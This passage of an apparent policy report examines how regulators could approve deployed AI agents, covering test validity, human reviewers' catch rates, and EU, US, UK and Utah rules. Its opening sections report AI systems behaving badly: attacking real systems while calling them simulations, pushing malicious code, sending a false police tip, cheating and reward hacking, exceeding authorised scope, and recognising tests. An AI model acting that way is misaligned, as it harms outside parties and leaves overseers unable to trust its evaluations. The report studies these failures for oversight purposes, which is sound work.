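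A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning while it was attacking real systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, AISI, 2026) describes a simulation of the AISI incident in which the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A bad result therefore deserves more weight than a good one, which may only mean that the model recognised the test.

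It is hard to tell whether a model did well on a test because it was trained better or because it knew it was being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The problem had already affected tests of Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false police tip. Anthropic declined to report full results from scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those scenarios were also very different from filling in a web form.

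### What carries over

Mythos 5 provides some of the best evidence that a model's tendencies can carry over from one setting to another. It behaved recklessly in an exercise built by Anthropic's outside partner and in a separate one from AISI. When Anthropic built new versions of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These were all hacking exercises, so they don't show how it would handle invoices. But a regulator who had seen the results before release would have had good reason to treat Mythos 5 differently from the other two.

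Other tests also found large differences between models. After an incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In AISI's hacking exercises, every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that the way developers train a model substantially shapes its behaviour. If so, a regulator could learn something from examining the model and its training that it could not learn from examining the operator.

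Behavior learned in training can also spread to other tasks. Vaid cites several studies, including 2025 papers by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, in which reward hacking on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. Abilities carry over between harnesses too, as GPT-6 Astra held the record on ARC-AGI-3 with both of the two harnesses, though its scores differed greatly between them.

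Claude Opus 5.5's clean record with Vaid's faulty tests looks like another trait that persists when the setting changes, but it would be risky to assume that other Claude models share it. In a separate 2026 study that Vaid describes, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Does the environment matter more than the model?

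The studies above allow some rough comparisons, in which either the model or its surroundings changed while the other stayed the same:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness, from standard to adapter | GPT-6 Astra at max effort | Score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% |
| The model, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | The standard harness | Score rose from 62.7% to 70.3% |
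| The shared record, from no accepted cheat to one | gpt-4.1 | Cheating rose from 9% to 86% |
| The model, from gpt-4.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 | An accepted cheat in the record | Cheating fell from 86% to zero |
| The model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test of staying within scope | Overstepping fell from 48% to zero |

Whether the model or the environment appears to matter more depends on which models and environments are compared. Two successive versions of one model may differ little on a test, while a harness that loses most of the model's reasoning severely handicaps the agent. The table therefore does not support a general claim that the environment matters more than the model.

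The results show that the model and its environment interact. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points and gpt-5.6-terra's by 41, but did not raise Claude Opus 5.5's. No single correction for a risky environment would therefore work for all three models. The FAA tests aircraft and runway together at sites with uneven ground for much the same reason.

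### Could a regulator measure the effect in advance?

A regulator could measure the effect of a change it already knows about. Vaid's method, which compares groups of about 80 agents that differ in one feature, would work with a real operator's harness and a copy of its environment. By the method used above for Category III landings, no failures in 84 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.5%. At that rate, the manufacturer with 2,000 invoices a month could still have 70 failures a month. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is practical for software and much easier than collecting a sample that large in aviation.

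It is harder to know which changes to test. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps probably remain. It calls building tests that represent behaviour in deployment an "open research problem". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that some misbehaviour appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than the company expects.

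Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to the same paper. Restricting access protects outsiders but can make a test less like the deployment it should represent, and perhaps easier for the model to recognise as a test.

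A regulator examining one deployment has a narrower task than a developer trying to anticipate every use of a model. For the manufacturer's payment agent, the regulator could copy the actual harness, the supplier database and a few months of invoices, add some forged invoices, and count the wrong payments the agent makes. Using real material might also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The results would apply only while the deployment stayed much the same, and the test would miss any kind of fraud the testers had not imagined.

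Some failures would therefore be found only after the agent had started work, and only if someone looked for them. One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents happened in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and did not find it until August.

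## When can supervising staff count towards an approval?

Supervising staff can count towards an approval if the operator has measured how often they catch the system's errors in realistic working conditions. Their presence alone is weak evidence that they will catch them. An authority that approves an AI agent because a person reviews its work is tolerating more errors from the agent, just as the FAA tolerates more errors from landing systems that warn the pilots in time. The authority therefore needs some reason to believe that the reviewer will catch those errors.

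### What a supervisor has to do

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to:

1. receive the information that would reveal the problem;
2. notice the problem;
3. know what to do about it;
4. have the authority to do it;
5. act before the harm occurs.

A clerk who checks an agent's payments can't spot a changed bank account if the screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount. Even if the clerk does spot the change, the payment may go through before they can get a manager's consent to hold it.

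An error gets through if any one step fails. If each of the five steps succeeds 98% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the supervisor stops 0.98^5, or about 90%, of errors. At 87% per step, the supervisor stops only about 50%.

Suppose that an agent errs in 1% of its actions and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. The share of actions that are wrong and get through is:

1% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.1%

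If a heavier workload cuts detection to 50%, the share of actions with an undetected error rises to 0.5%, even though the agent's own error rate hasn't changed. Reviewers are often busier because the agent is taking more actions, which further increases the number of missed errors. At 1,000 actions a day and 90% detection, one error a day gets through, compared with ten at 2,000 actions and 50% detection.

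### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, found that the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

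The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid one without braking harder than its design allowed. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking only to make a crash less severe, so the response was left to the driver, who began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

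She had completed Uber's three-week training programme, which taught drivers to watch for jaywalking pedestrians, and had covered the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience. She had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She failed at the second step, noticing the problem. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

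Uber had also removed other protections. It had cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

Uber could have measured its drivers' attention, because each car had a camera pointed at them. Managers rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the video of the driver in the Tempe crash. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring attention in real time.

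Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests. But this test would have passed a process that required only a trained driver in each car.

### The pilots of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing everyone aboard. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

Boeing had relied on the pilots to handle such a malfunction. According to the magazine Flying, Boeing assumed they would easily recognise it as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail's adjustment keeps moving without a command. It therefore left MCAS out of their training. On the accident flights, however, several warnings went off at once, and the crews did not immediately carry out the right procedure.

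The problem began when the design was approved. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) urged the FAA to change how manufacturers allow for pilots' responses. An NTSB summary said that FAA guidance permitted assumptions about those responses without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not tested the effect of all the possible alerts together. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

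The developer of an AI agent could make the same mistake. It might accept a certain kind of error, assuming a reviewer will catch it, without telling operators that its safety case depends on that reviewer or checking what else the reviewer will have on screen at the time.

### Remote assistants in San Francisco and Austin

During the San Francisco power cut described above, Waymo's remote assistants could not keep up with the vehicles' requests for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet.

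Waymo (2026) later gave state regulators a timeline. The first lights went out at about noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles worked in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

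The delays also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the vehicles' effects from those of the blackout.

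A modest rise in demand can make a prompt team far too slow. Ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, almost nobody waits long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour it holds 300 requests, and a vehicle joining it will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to a company post (Waymo, 2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles, which may be plenty on a normal day. It is unclear how many were available to San Francisco during the blackout. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

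Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. More staff might not have solved everything, because some robotaxis were blocking others and assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, this is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle separately.

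Waymo has since given its vehicles information about power cuts and added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. But an earthquake or a phone network failure could cause a sudden rise in requests about something else.

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The vehicle sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

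The vehicle had stopped correctly, but the assistant's answer led it to pass the bus. The earlier calculation leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers catch 90% of an agent's errors but also turn 0.2% of its correct actions into wrong ones, the overall error rate is about 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

The best recent data on how people supervise AI agents comes from coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

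Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out what users miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

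Human reviewers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. If an agent errs in 1% of its actions and its reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, uncaught errors still make up 0.86% of its actions, which is hardly better than the 1% with no reviewer.

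Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtle error would presumably have been harder to catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users seem to review some other decisions more closely. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety, since a user may want something else built. But an operator could reasonably ask its staff to judge a few plans carefully instead of hundreds of individual commands.

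Real workplaces also change how they review as the volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

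| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. An authority that approved this company's process in early 2025, believing that people reviewed nearly all the code, would have been wrong a year later.

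The reduced review caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews had not been catching much. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, security incidents and later maintenance problems. The findings are therefore a reason to worry about losing human review, but also not to assume that it is always valuable.

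### When the agent and the reviewer miss the same things

The multiplication at the start of this section is valid only if reviewers catch the agent's actual errors as often as they caught the errors in the test that produced the 90% figure. Often they won't, because whatever misled the agent can also mislead the reviewer.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments. Seventy are slips such as swapped digits, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other 30 are payments on convincing forged invoices, and reviewers catch only 10% of those because they see the same forgery as the agent. Seven slips and 27 forgeries get through, which is 0.34% of all payments. If reviewers caught 90% of all errors, it would be 0.1%. The three radio receivers on the Boeing 777 at Munich had the same weakness, since they all relied on one beam, which was distorted.

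In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If human errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 13.6% of those, or 16, but they caught six. Adding the human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than to the 90.5% expected from independent errors. The testers and the classifier apparently both had more trouble recognising the same commands.

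Using several AI reviewers does not remove the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. These figures cover what reviewers found, not what they missed. But reviewers who notice the same things probably miss the same things too, so a company that replaces three people with three copies of one model should not expect three independent checks.

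### What an authority could require

An operator can measure how often its staff catch errors by planting known errors in their normal work, with a safeguard that stops any planted error from taking effect. By the method used above for Category III landings, a reviewer who catches all of 29 planted errors has shown a catch rate above 90%, with 95% confidence. With 100 planted errors, the reviewer can miss up to four and still show this.

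The planted errors need to be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. For the manufacturer with 2,000 invoices a month, one error in every 200 invoices would give ten a month, so a clean test would take about three months. The planted errors should include forgeries as well as slips, and some should come late in a long shift.

Planted errors also keep staff in practice. The manufacturer's clerk sees only about two real errors a month and may forget what they look like. Airlines give pilots refresher training for the same reason. The people tested should be typical of those who will do the job. After the 737 MAX crashes, HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests of pilots' responses include regular airline pilots, not only highly experienced test pilots.

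**Qualifications** are easier to check than performance but give an authority less information. California already sets them for remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers a US Senate inquiry into seven self-driving companies. It criticises Waymo because half of its assistants work overseas and need only a driving licence from the country where they work. It is reasonable to require knowledge of the road rules where the cars drive, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so working in the US does not always prevent such errors.

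**Staffing.** A ratio of staff to vehicles or agents is useful only if the authority also knows how often each one requests help. All seven companies refused to give Markey's office that figure. An authority could require it for the busiest hour as well as the average one, and reassess the operation if the load per person rises by a stated amount. Such a limit would have drawn attention to the doubled load on the software company's reviewers.

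The Senate inquiry found average one-way delays of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds between vehicles and remote staff, and there is no federal standard for these delays. They matter a great deal when someone is steering a car remotely. For a stopped vehicle waiting for advice, the time until a person answers matters much more. California's new rules set a 30-second response time on the communication links for first responders, according to The Robot Report. By comparison, the call in December lasted 53 minutes.

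If supervising staff don't answer, a payment agent can usually hold the payment, but a robotaxi that waits in a junction blocks traffic. An authority therefore can't assume that waiting is safe.

Drills can test how a team copes with an emergency, which ordinary work won't show. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to have companies test them with the city in tabletop exercises and, where asked, on-road ones. Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and a co-author had proposed simulations of this kind two months before the blackout. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. A drill that autumn might have revealed whether Waymo had fixed the problem.

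If a company runs many AI agents, a drill could make all of them refer cases to their reviewers at once, as might happen after a supplier changes its invoice format.

### Is the supervisor there to take the blame?

Critics argue that a named supervisor may do little for safety and mainly give everyone else someone to blame. The operator can cite human oversight in its application and then blame the supervisor after an accident. A legal duty to provide oversight, such as the EU's for high-risk AI, could encourage this if companies met it by merely naming a supervisor.

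The NTSB gave the Tempe driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, because the same report describes how drivers inevitably lose vigilance after many uneventful trips. In his view, terms such as "automation complacency" locate the fault in a person's mind. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and it attributed Uber's contribution to an inadequate safety culture. But Green has reason to question why it ranked the driver's failure above Uber's. If most people would stop paying attention after 70 quiet trips, a company that relies on one person's attention has designed a poor safeguard.

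An operator can test supervision as it would any other component. Uber had the cameras to do so, and Anthropic's experiment needed only one altered request per session. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors makes it harder to blame an individual, because a reviewer who misses an error that nine in ten colleagues also miss has done nothing unusual. The responsibility then falls on whoever decided to rely on that review.

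Tests can measure how often staff catch common errors, but not whether they would catch a once-in-a-decade emergency that nobody thought to simulate. People may also try harder when they know they are being tested, although Anthropic's testers knew this and still missed most of the dangerous commands.

If an operator cannot show that its reviewers catch errors, the authority should judge the deployment as if it were unsupervised, though it could still let the operator keep the reviewers, since they may do some good. For the manufacturer whose clerk approves every payment, the authority would then ask whether two wrong payments a month, of any size, are acceptable.

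## What do current laws and regulators approve when an AI agent is deployed?

Most operators can deploy an AI agent without anyone's permission. Where the law does require permission, it usually depends on the company's line of business or on the computer system the agent belongs to. Two arrangements come fairly close to joint approval. US federal agencies authorise their own computer systems, and an agreement in Utah lets a company use AI to renew prescriptions.

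| | Permission needed before use? | Model | Environment | Supervising staff | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Duties on the developer | Not covered | Not covered | No licence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually not from an authority; the provider assesses its own system | Covered as part of the system | Covered by the stated purpose | Operator must choose competent people | Duties, but no licence |
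| US federal authorisation to operate | Yes, from a senior official | Covered if inside the system's boundary | Covered up to the boundary | Covered partly, by security controls | The agency authorises its own system |
| British financial regulation | Yes, if the activity is regulated | No separate approval | No separate approval | Senior managers need approval | Licensed |
| Utah's prescription agreement | Yes, to be excused from state rules | Covered as part of the service | Listed drugs and existing prescriptions | Physician review in three phases | One named company |
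| White House accord | No | Developer's own controls | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary commitments |

### Models and purposes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one group of duties for developers of general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. General-purpose models, which include the language models behind most agents, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The developer of such a model must document it, give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

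The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product such as a lift, or is itself a product such as a medical device, provided the product already needs an outside assessment.

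The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, describes this use in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. It therefore largely decides what its system has to be safe for, as the developer of a self-driving car does when it writes an operational design domain.

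An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter checks every ranking, but none of the manufacturer's three ways of paying suppliers would be high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. The Act classifies agents mainly by what their decisions are about, and much less by how freely they can act. That makes sense for protecting people from unfair decisions, but a company can remove the clerk from its payment process without entering a stricter category.

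Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. So do some products, including many medical devices, and their assessors also check the AI requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

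The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervising staff should be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The operator then has duties of its own:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose;
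- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Public bodies, and some lenders and insurers, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. An operator can take on the provider's duties by giving a system a high-risk purpose that its provider never intended, such as using a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

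These duties cover most of what a joint approval would examine, but they are split between two companies. The provider has to anticipate who will supervise the system, as Boeing did with pilots, and the operator has to rely on the provider's account of the system's limits. For most listed uses, no authority checks beforehand how well the two companies' work fits together. The Act also doesn't set a minimum rate at which supervising staff must catch errors.

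For now, most of the high-risk duties don't apply at all, because amendments in 2026 postponed them:

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for the listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
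| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An operator that starts using a hiring agent in December 2026 therefore has another year before the Act requires it to assign a competent supervisor. Even then, the high-risk rules will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Data protection, discrimination and other laws apply in the meantime.

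### Authorisation to operate in US federal computing

A US federal agency needs an authorisation to operate before it runs a computer system, and that includes any AI agent within the system. The procedure comes from Special Publication 800-37, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose current version the US standards agency NIST published in 2018. In outline:

1. The agency draws an authorisation boundary around the components that the decision will cover.
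2. It rates the harm that a leak, corrupted data or an outage would cause, and chooses security and privacy controls to match.
3. Assessors check whether the controls work.
4. An authorising official reviews the assessment and the plan for fixing any remaining weaknesses, then grants or refuses the authorisation.
5. The agency monitors the system, and a significant change can lead to a new decision.

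The authorising official must be a senior government official and can't be a contractor. By signing the authorisation, this person accepts the remaining risk to the agency, to individuals and to the country, and can attach conditions or an expiry date. If an agent then leaks thousands of tax records, a named official has already taken responsibility for running it. However, the official usually belongs to the agency that wants the system, so the authorisation is less independent than an FAA inspector's approval of an airline.

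The choice of boundary matters a great deal for agents. Suppose an agency uses an agent to update benefit recipients' addresses. The boundary might include the harness, the claims database and the log server, but the model may run on a commercial cloud service with its own authorisation, and the agency's email may also be authorised separately. NIST's definition excludes separately authorised systems from the boundary, even when they are connected to the system under review.

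An AI agent's environment can be larger than its authorisation boundary. If the agent can use email, for example, it can send one claimant's details to another claimant through a system that its authorisation doesn't cover. The agency has to protect the connections between systems, but its official may know less about what happens in the systems at the other end.

**Type authorisation** covers systems that an agency installs in many places. The agency prepares one set of documents for a standard version of the system, with instructions for installing and configuring it. Each site must then follow those instructions and supply local protections, such as locked equipment rooms and vetted staff.

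If the benefits agency installed the same agent in 40 offices, it could assess the common software once and have each office show that its own arrangements met the stated conditions. An office that gave the agent wider permissions would no longer match the standard version. The assessment would be broader than an aircraft's type approval because it includes conditions about where the system will run.

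The framework's main weakness for this purpose is its focus on security and privacy. An agent could pass every control and still misread one letter in 50. An authorising official can ask about such errors, but the framework doesn't set a test for them. The term "joint authorization" can also mislead, because NIST uses it for a decision that several officials sign, whatever the decision covers.

### British finance regulates the activity

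In British finance, a company needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before it carries on a regulated activity, such as giving investment advice. The permission belongs to the company and lists its allowed activities. The FCA also approves senior managers individually, but it doesn't separately approve the software a company uses or the reviewers who oversee that software.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published on 24 November, explains how this applies to AI agents. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), some products will need authorisation at launch and others may need it later as they develop. For example, an app that compares loans might not need authorisation until its developer lets it arrange one. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies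 may have to repeat their assessment as they extend a product.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a business may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider, and that the FCA will intervene where necessary if companies offer regulated services without authorisation.

A firm that already has permission can generally add an agent without applying for new permission, provided that the agent's activities fall within the existing one. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the agent. According to Albu, the FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. These questions concern the deployment, but the firm may not have to answer them until after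 the agent has started work.

The manufacturer wouldn't need the FCA's permission to pay its own suppliers, since it isn't providing a payment service to anyone else. But its bank would have to think about the agent, because the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Firms also need to work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to and what it may do. The bank could therefore refuse the unsupervised deployment even though no regulator had examined it.

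Business Quarter reports that, under the FCA's advice to consumers, a consumer can approve each of an agent's transactions or let the agent act within limits set beforehand. These options correspond roughly to the manufacturer's drafting and capped deployments, but the consumer chooses between them, and the FCA doesn't authorise either choice.

The competition, data protection and communications regulators have taken a similar position, in a statement made with the FCA on 30 October 2026 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates the four. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. It doesn't create a new licensing scheme, so an agent that books a holiday, handles personal data and moves money could raise questions for three of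 them without any one of them approving the whole service.

The regulators can advise before launch only if companies come to them. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they described their work and what they expect of companies, and complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore also points out that the government has no published position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf.

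The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, recommended considering whether the present boundary still suits AI intermediaries, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It also found that about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set.

### Utah's agreement on prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, the US state of Utah made an agreement with the health technology company Doctronic that permits the company's AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, under stated supervision. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

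The waiver came through Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI service. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months and incorporates the company's proposal and safety protocol. The company may not use the waiver for any service outside that proposal, and changes to the proposal need the office's written consent. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

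Under the agreement, the waiver "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's use of AI, but the office's public web page describes the pilot as approved. For a joint approval, the waiver's legal effect matters more than whether it is called an approval. It allows Doctronic to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, but only on the stated terms. Patients keep their right to sue if the system harms them.

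Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) says the contract lets Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Doctronic can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change the treatment. The patient must be in Utah, prove their identity with a document and a selfie, and pay $4. Doctronic checks for an earlier prescription in a database connected to about 95% of pharmacies.

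The system must also check for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

Physicians review less of the system's work as the pilot progresses:

| Phase | Patients, as Healthesystems describes the contract | Physician review |
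|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, soon after the system issues it |
| Three | The rest of the pilot | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Before Doctronic can move to the next phase, Utah requires it to show consistent safety in the current one as well as meet the required numbers. Moving to the next phase reduces human review, similar to how an airline earns lower visibility limits.

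It isn't entirely clear whether physicians must review renewals for the first 250 patients in total or the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, as Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch. If the 192 drugs fell into 20 classes, the per-class rule would require 5,000 reviews. With 250 patients in total, there would be little more than one patient per drug on average, and some drugs might reach phase two without any reviewed renewals.

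By the method used above for Category III landings, 250 patients without a serious error would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of such errors. If there were none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the bound would be about 0.24%. Those results would be useful evidence about common mistakes but little evidence about a rare and dangerous drug interaction.

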